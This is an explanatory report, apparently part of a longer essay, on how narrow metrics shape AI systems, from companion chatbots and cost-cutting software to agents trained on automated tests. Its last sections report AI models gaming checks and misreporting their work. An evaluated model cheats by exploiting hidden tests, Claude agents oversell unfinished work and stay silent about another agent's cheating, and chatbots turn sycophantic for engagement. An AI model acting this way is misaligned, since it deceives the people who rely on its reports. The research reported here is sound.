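Following people for longer doesn't resolve this by itself. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported feeling more emotionally isolated on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.

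The most direct evidence so far comes from an experiment in France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The daily conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and reduced life satisfaction.

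The experiment involved more than 12,000 people (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*), enough to detect very small effects, so a statistically clear increase in loneliness could still be slight. It also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of dwelling on personal matters every day, because nobody in the control group was asked to do so with a friend or a diary. Kirk and colleagues found a hint that the subject matters. Participants they assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD, than those who discussed government policy with the same chatbots.

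### Relief that doesn't last until morning

Other experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots as a possible remedy. According to De Freitas's description of the results in Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot built to be caring and friendly. This happened consistently over a week of use, and the loneliest people benefited most. But participants were no less lonely at the start of the next day than they had been at the start of the first.

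Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, took this pattern as a sign of addictive technology, since people wake up lonely again and go back to the chatbot. The pattern alone doesn't establish addiction, just as getting hungry again the day after a meal doesn't show that food makes people hungrier. Addiction would be a better description if people woke up lonelier as they kept using the chatbot. The French experiment suggests that they might, but De Freitas's results don't.

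The value of temporary relief also depends on what else people could do with the time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, and there was no sign that it did harm.

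These results are compatible if talking to a chatbot comforts people for an evening but doesn't help them make friends. Hourly or daily ratings would then measure the comfort but not the lack of progress. Someone who used the chatbot instead of texting a classmate would be worse off, even if the chatbot did no direct damage.

### How closely the experiments resemble real products

None of these experiments compared a chatbot trained for engagement with one trained for a broader objective. Cheng and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues, gave chatbots behaviour that training for engagement may produce and measured its effects. Fang and colleagues varied the voice and the subject of conversation. The French participants used commercial products, whose training may have rewarded approval or engagement among other things.

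The behaviour these studies tested exists in products. Cheng and colleagues adjusted their flattering chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and the average rose by almost one point a year. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3. In their experiment, engagement and attachment peaked at a λ of 0.5 and were lower at 1, apparently because the chatbot became too friendly.

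A company tuning a typical 2025 model for engagement would therefore have had a reason to make it friendlier, but only up to a point. Kirk and colleagues found that models have become more sociable, and suggest that training on ratings of single conversations may explain this. Their data don't show the cause, however, and a company might also make a chatbot friendlier because its customers ask for that.

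Relationship-seeking and sycophancy also tend to occur together. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, raising λ from −1.5 to 1.5 increased the model's sycophancy score from 37% to 89%. Some of the effects they attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from sycophancy.

A product's design can also encourage people to stay, however the model was trained. Cohen's *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were addicted to chatbots or becoming so. One of the study's examples is the account deletion page on Character.AI, a site for talking to fictional characters, which warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". The study can't show how common such addiction is, because it looked only at people who were already worried about it.

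De Freitas similarly said that his own experiments had tested the "raw capability" of the technology, whereas companies that put it inside apps may have other incentives. A company could use the same capability to encourage people to go out and talk to others, or to keep them talking to the chatbot.

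## Systems built to cut costs

Companies routinely measure costs, and AI systems use them in different ways. A model can predict spending as a proxy for something harder to measure, such as illness. A company can tune a system to reduce costs. Developers can also give a system another aim, such as answering questions correctly, and limit how much it spends on each answer.

| Role of cost | Example | How it can go wrong |
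|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for something else | Predicting patients' spending to find those who most need help | Spending differs between people for reasons other than illness |
| Quantity to minimise | Scheduling shop staff for as few paid hours as possible | The savings come from things the accounts leave out |
| Limit on another aim | Sending easy questions to a cheaper model | The limit is too tight for hard questions |

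The claim that systems optimised for narrow metrics do worse over long periods applies mainly to systems that minimise cost. A proxy metric can fail even when nobody is trying to reduce spending, and a system with a spending limit still has a broader objective than minimising cost.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

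The programmes are meant for people with the greatest future health needs, but no single number in a patient's records measures need, so the algorithm predicted future healthcare costs instead. This is a reasonable starting point because sicker people usually cost more to treat. But as *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains, Black patients typically have lower costs because they are less likely to seek or receive care. An algorithm trained on past spending therefore predicts lower future costs for them.

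Suppose two people are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. If the algorithm predicts both figures correctly and the programme accepts everyone above $10,000, only the first person gets extra help, although the second may need it more.

According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Predicting costs over a longer period, such as ten years, would not have helped either, because spending would still leave out the care that people never received.

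The remedy is to predict something closer to need. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate doesn't measure how much those patients' health would improve. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate. It also notes that their findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

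In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in healthcare algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. Researchers have also developed ways to catch this kind of error earlier. The bias checklist includes a check on whether the predicted quantity is a good proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for comparing possible outcomes, using total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The method needed data on only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, to identify the least biased outcome. However, it can compare only recorded outcomes, and a list of chronic conditions also omits undiagnosed illnesses.

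### Shifts fitted to labour cost

Many retailers change their employees' hours from week to week. Equitable Growth's *Stable work hours for U.S. workers are a hidden source of profits* explains that these schedules appear to save on labour but can have hidden costs. The clothing retailer Gap let researchers test this in a randomised trial, which Williams, Lambert and colleagues first reported in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (2018).

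The trial ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago, 19 of which adopted more stable schedules. Shifts in those stores had fixed start and end times, and employees worked the same shifts each week where possible. Some part-time staff received a "soft guarantee" of 20 or more hours a week, and employees could use an app to offer shifts to one another.

UChicago News reported initial results of a 7% rise in median sales and a 5% rise in labour productivity. The later analysis in *Management Science* found a smaller sales rise of 3.3% and a 1.8% reduction in labour. Together these raised productivity by 5.1%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*.

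The fall in labour is the most relevant result for the claim that optimising for a narrow metric can worsen performance on that metric. The usual schedules were meant to save labour, but stores with stable schedules used less. Equitable Growth attributes the saving to greater effort and less lateness. A schedule based only on paid hours doesn't account for either, much as the bonuses in Holmström and Milgrom's model don't reward unmeasured work.

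The trial is only indirect evidence about AI, because it randomised working practices, not the objective of a scheduling program, and introduced several changes at once. It therefore can't show what a program would do if its designers designed it to optimise for sales or stability as well as hours. It does show that someone designing such a program could save more labour by accepting schedules that look less efficient on paper.

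### Decisions about care after hospital

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more money when it covers less care. Rehabilitation after a hospital stay is expensive, and several large insurers have used software to help manage it.

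In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, over a program called nH Predict from its subsidiary naviHealth. According to the complaint, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with the records of 6 million others to estimate how long the patient should stay.

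On this description, nH Predict forecasts the length of a stay and does not itself minimise cost. The families allege that the company used the forecast as a limit and disciplined staff who departed from it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast. If so, the narrow metric was the one used to judge employees. Even an accurate forecast of the typical stay is too short for many patients, because people recover at different speeds.

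The company denies the central allegation. A naviHealth spokesman told CBS News that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The lawsuit is best known for its claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

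In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers it studied denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. Out of every 100 denials, about 17 were reversed, one was upheld and 82 were never challenged.

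NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of those, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. These figures raise doubts about naviHealth's decisions, but they concern admission to a facility, while the lawsuit is largely about when insurers stop paying for a stay. The inspector general's summary doesn't mention nH Predict.

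*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the denial rate for care after a hospital stay at UnitedHealthcare, the company's insurance arm, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the insurer was introducing several kinds of automation. The report doesn't determine whether software or people caused the rise. nH Predict can't account for all of UnitedHealthcare's denials, because naviHealth doesn't use it for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, according to a company declaration that the judge accepted. Yet in June 2024 UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers, according to a letter from the subcommittee (2026).

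The Senate report has clearer evidence about cost-cutting at another insurer, CVS. In 2021 CVS introduced a program that used AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. CVS also tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" for inpatient admissions, and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought should be denied. In 2022 CVS gave lower priority to a plan to require fewer advance approvals, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

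These documents record projected savings, not what happened to patients. But they suggest that a cost metric can keep improving while patients lose care they need, which would support the welfare claim but not the own-metric claim. A wrongful denial costs the insurer little if the patient doesn't appeal, so the insurer's accounts may never show the mistake.

The courts have not decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The families' surviving legal claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth's documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims, and the families say the company used AI instead. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how the program works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement (*Order on Motion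 to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company doesn't have to hand over the source code.

In August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence concerning the families' argument that members overpaid for their insurance. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) sets out that argument. Under the schedule in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the families have until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent other members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Large damages could still turn the alleged savings into a loss for the company.

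### Klarna's customer service

A dissatisfied shopper can usually go elsewhere, unlike a patient who has lost insurance cover. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million chats and resolved them in less than two minutes on average. Finextra reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Klarna had also reduced its workforce from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left.

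In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna began testing a system in which customer service agents log in and work remotely. Klarna hoped these agents would eventually replace the few thousand it employed through other companies.

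This change was limited, because the new agents were meant to replace outsourced workers, not the AI assistant. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance agents for customer service. The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and by early 2026 Klarna said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

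Klarna's figures also make it hard to tell what went wrong. The company told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% since the assistant's launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Siemiatkowski may have been referring to difficult cases that don't show up in these averages, or to the quality of outsourced staff. Like most company reversals, this one had no control group. It shows that Klarna's chief executive came to think the company had put too much weight on cost, but not how much worse its service became or whether it lost customers.

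### Cheaper models and shorter reasoning

AI companies also have to control the cost of running their models. A router is a program that estimates how hard each question is and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. Ideally, it uses the expensive model when:

V × (p₂ − p₁) > c₂ − c₁

Here V is the value of a correct answer, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the cheap and expensive models answer correctly, and c₁ and c₂ are the models' costs. The router has to estimate p₁ and p₂ before either model answers.

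Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard. The cheap model costs 1 unit per question and the expensive one costs 10.

| Policy | Easy questions answered correctly | Hard questions answered correctly | All questions answered correctly | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the expensive model | 96% | 80% | 94.4% | 10 |
| Send only hard questions to the expensive model | 95% | 80% | 93.5% | 1.9 |
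| Do the same, but miss half the hard questions | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 1.45 |
| Always use the cheap model | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 1 |

Perfect routing saves 81% of the cost and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. A router that misses half the hard questions is even cheaper, but people with hard questions get many more wrong answers. Its overall accuracy still looks respectable because an average over ordinary questions largely hides these errors.

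Small losses in accuracy also compound over long tasks. If any one error ruins a 20-step task and errors are independent, a fall in accuracy from 96% to 95% per step cuts the share of tasks completed from 44% to 36%.

The other common way to save money is to limit reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each extra word costs money. Developers can impose a maximum length, or train the model with a reward such as:

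Reward = C − λT

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and λ sets the penalty for length. Suppose that reasoning for 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000 raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 96% on easy problems and from 30% to 80% on hard ones.

With λ at 0.05, short reasoning earns an average reward of 0.90 on easy problems and long reasoning earns 0.46, so the model learns to be brief on them. On hard problems, long reasoning still earns more, at 0.30 compared with 0.25. If the developer raises λ to 0.06, short reasoning earns more on hard problems too, at 0.24 compared with 0.20, and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 30%. Accuracy on easy problems stays at 95%. A slightly larger penalty can therefore cause a sudden loss of accuracy that would barely show in a test made up mostly of easy problems.

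OpenAI's ChatGPT router shows that cost and quality aren't the only considerations. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, the router began sending some free users' questions to a slower, more expensive reasoning model. As a result, free users' use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% in four months, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), which summarises a WIRED report.

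On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number affected at hundreds of millions and describes Instant as the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

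OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, says the change was meant to "maximise choice". The title of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes it to cost instead. The summary of WIRED's report adds that the router had reduced daily active users, because people preferred a quick answer to a better one. If that is right, cost and daily use were both reasons to choose the cheaper model, and answer quality was the only reason to keep the router. The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better.

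None of these figures measures how many answers got worse. People with hard questions could still choose the reasoning model, but earlier, when free users had to choose models themselves, apparently fewer than 1% of their requests went to reasoning models. Four months is too short to tell whether people would have come to value the better answers.

OpenAI has since changed the models again. Its help page now lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free and Go users, and the same model handles their requests for longer reasoning. Paying subscribers can use larger models.

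### Savings without measurable harm

Some cost-cutting leaves quality intact or improves it. Gap's stable schedules reduced labour while sales rose. Wu and colleagues' writing assistant helped people produce better documents despite its penalty for length. Its reward also measured the finished work, so it could not score well just by being brief. Their experiment doesn't show whether the assistant would have done better without the penalty.

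Insurance software can also save money without refusing anyone care. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a program that helped doctors and nurses check requests, after hearing that it reduced the time per case by six to ten minutes. A reviewer still had to verify the main evidence. If such a program only speeds up approvals, patients get an answer sooner and the insurer pays its staff for fewer hours. Another model the company tested that year also saved time but increased denials. According to the committee's minutes, denials rose because the model found evidence that earlier reviews had missed. It may have been correcting mistakes or finding more reasons to refuse.

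The company can't distinguish these possibilities by measuring the time saved per case. It would need independent doctors to review a random sample of its decisions, including denials that nobody appealed. It would also have to be willing to accept smaller savings, since the Senate investigators found that CVS saved far more by denying requests than by automating approvals.

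## Agents rewarded for passing checks on long tasks

Developers who train agents also find some results much easier to measure than others. A computer can test a program in seconds, but judging whether the program is well designed takes a skilled person's time, so it is tempting to reward agents for passing automatic checks. If the ability claim is right, optimising a system for such a narrow metric should make it less able to complete long tasks with many steps. But agents have become much better at long tasks since early 2025, though work that passes the checks often isn't good enough to use.

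### How a program's tests train an agent

A checkable reward is a training signal that software calculates automatically. The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and lets it read files, run commands and edit code. When the model stops, software runs a set of tests and turns the result into a number, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in successful attempts and less likely to repeat those in failed ones.

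Some training methods compare each attempt with others at the same task. If two of an agent's eight attempts pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing attempt is then 0.75 above average and each failing one 0.25 below. Training reinforces everything the model did in the passing attempts, including pointless detours, and discourages what it did in the failing ones. Over many tasks, the effects on detours tend to cancel out, because detours are equally common in passing and failing attempts. But training keeps reinforcing a trick that fools the tests, because the trick makes attempts pass.

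With this method, an agent learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of getting a mix of passes and failures in eight attempts, compared with 99% for one that succeeds half the time. Developers therefore need tasks that the agent can already do sometimes, and longer ones as it improves.

This reward measures very little, but it depends on the result at the end of the task, like AlphaZero's single number per game. An early decision earns credit if it leads to a working program hours later. The reward leaves out anything the tests don't measure and anything that happens after the task, such as whether another programmer can understand the code next year.

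Since errors compound, a small gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can manage. If any mistake makes the task fail and each step succeeds with probability p, the agent completes half of all tasks that have ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is about 14 steps when p is 95% and 69 steps when p is 99%, so cutting the error rate to a fifth makes the manageable task about five times as long. The formula leaves out agents' ability to notice and repair their mistakes, which rewarding the finished result encourages.

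*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025, developers were training all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Models made striking progress that year in subjects where a computer can easily verify the answer. On one set of doctoral-level science questions, for example, the best score rose from about 75% to 85% in less than a year.

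### Growth in the length of tasks

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model usually takes several times less.

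To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model that completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 15% of day-long ones has a time horizon of two hours.

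The first four estimates below come from a table that METR (2026) published in January. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
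| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its chart in April 2025 and the early Mythos Preview in May 2026, so the longest horizon on the chart grew at least sixteenfold in little more than a year. The exact rate is less certain, partly because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that affected its estimates, so the January figures are not strictly comparable with later ones. The estimated rate also depends on the tasks used, since horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 with the January set but every 109 days with the previous set.

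When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models now complete nearly all the tasks. The January set had 228 tasks, and only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had to estimate, rather than measure, the human time for 26 of those 31.

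Completing half of all tasks of a given length is also a low standard for many jobs. At a stricter standard of 80%, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

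Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that equal multiples of human time represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty increased steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in the steadier range. Growth rates that start with GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, are more likely to exaggerate progress.

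### Other possible causes

These gains count against the idea that rewarding agents for passing narrow checks leaves them unable to do long tasks. They don't show how much the checks contributed, because developers changed many other things over the same period and none of these comparisons was between copies of the same model trained with different rewards.

Bengio and colleagues say that the improvements of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, which suggests that the training method mattered more than scale. More recent gains may also have come from AI helping to build AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and gave their conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they found that scores on well-specified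 tests were rising very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other resources explains much of the acceleration. Even if AI assistance explains most of it, checkable rewards may have contributed indirectly, by producing the models that assisted the researchers.

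The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect the results. When METR moved its tests to a different system in January, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164 on the same tasks, while its estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. Chance could explain most of these differences, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old system when METR compared their scores task by task.

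METR's tasks also closely resemble those suited to training with checkable rewards. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. A model trained with such rewards should do especially well on them, regardless of how well it does on other kinds of tasks.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, gives agents real problems from public software projects. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rejected about half of the AI contributions that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They objected to code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

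If an agent passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers reject half of those solutions, it has produced ready-to-use solutions for only 30% of the problems. The rejected solutions may still be useful, since maintainers also reject work by people, who can usually revise and resubmit it. But a company that counts every solution that passes the tests as finished would overestimate its finished work by a factor of two.

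Automatic scoring also restricts which tasks a test can include. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Software has to be able to check the solutions, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. Agents don't have to coordinate or compete with others, and few tasks require them to use a limited resource efficiently or penalise a single mistake. Agents have also improved at real work, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

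OpenAI employees gave agents research tasks, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share that the agents completed without human help, grouped by how long each task would have taken a person. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two reported figures for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
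| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Agents' success on tasks lasting several hours at least doubled in seven months, so they made large gains on work that nobody had designed as a test. But the length of task they could complete reliably seems to have barely changed. That is less certain because tasks short enough for 80% success are well outside the range of the data used to draw the curve.

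Naam has examined OpenAI's data in more detail and also finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. He estimates that the equivalent task length at Google is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and he argues that the gap is growing.

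Part of this gap comes from comparing different people. METR's human times come from professionals new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project may be as much as ten times faster, so a task that METR classes as ten hours long might take OpenAI's own staff one hour. If the full tenfold difference applied, the remaining gap would be only three- or fourfold. The benchmark estimates are also extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured on the models in use at the two companies.

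Employees also choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rates understate progress if employees attempt more ambitious work as the agents improve, and they overstate what agents can do if employees keep the most awkward tasks for themselves.

The average also combines very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run the company's models. An agent could therefore be dependable for one part of a project and fail at most of another.

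### GPT-5.6 Sol: three answers from one test

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

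METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how it scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the scoring rule can have this effect. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% (40 out of 80) if the cheating attempts are excluded. The 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, longer if it counts as success, and exactly their length if the cheating attempts are excluded. If the success rate is still above 50%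 on the longest tasks available, the horizon has to be estimated by extending the curve beyond them, and a few attempts can then change the estimate by hundreds of hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest of METR's three estimates puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The highest is 24 times longer, which would amount to more than a year of progress at the rate METR had estimated since 2024. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

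A developer that trains an agent on automatic tests faces the same scoring problem, but the consequences are greater because training makes an undetected exploit more likely if the reward software counts it as a success. METR flags suspicious attempts with language models and keyword searches, then has several people review them. This is practical for about 1,000 attempts per model but would be far more expensive for the number used in training. Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves, as in MONA, would discourage some multi-step exploits.

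METR tested the finished model, not versions trained in different ways, so its results don't show that checkable rewards caused Sol's cheating. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats.

### Work that is hard to check

When no test can settle whether a task is complete, an agent can appear to succeed just by describing its work well. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that this happens often. Its author used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large, difficult projects and found that the models oversold their results, left out problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. These faults were most common on tasks that were large, hard for a program to check or unlike ordinary software engineering.

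In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks, so that a user could interrupt them. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and didn't add a way to interrupt tasks. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent described the leftover code as an "additive approach" that kept the program compatible with older uses. It said it hadn't made the conversion only when the author asked directly.

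On longer projects, such errors can affect later work. The author once had several agents try different ways to raise a score, then asked another agent to combine their methods. One method scored much higher because it cheated. The combining agent didn't point this out, though it identified the cheating as soon as the author asked. By then the author had wasted time refining a mixture that included the cheating method.

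One remedy is to have a second AI model judge the whole result, which is a broader objective than passing tests. The author found that this helped, but the reviewing models often accepted misleading summaries. They could rate attempts that cheated and exaggerated above honest ones that had achieved more. They caught more cheating when told exactly what kind to look for, but that requires someone to anticipate it.

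The author suspects that the main cause is poor grading during training on tasks that are hard to check. If a grader penalises a visible failure more than missing work, an agent gets a higher reward by skipping the difficult part and not mentioning it. A penalty for length would also reward stopping early. The author noticed that the agents avoided testing whole programs and preferred narrow tests that were almost sure to pass, as if training had taught them to avoid failed tests.

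In this explanation, the problem is unreliable grading of work that automatic tests can't assess, so it doesn't follow that broader objectives are always better. An exact test of a narrow result may well train an agent better than a broad judgement that a confident summary can influence. A broader reward is an improvement only if the judge can tell good work from work that only looks good. Otherwise, training can produce the kind of gap between apparent and true quality that overoptimisation experiments measure.

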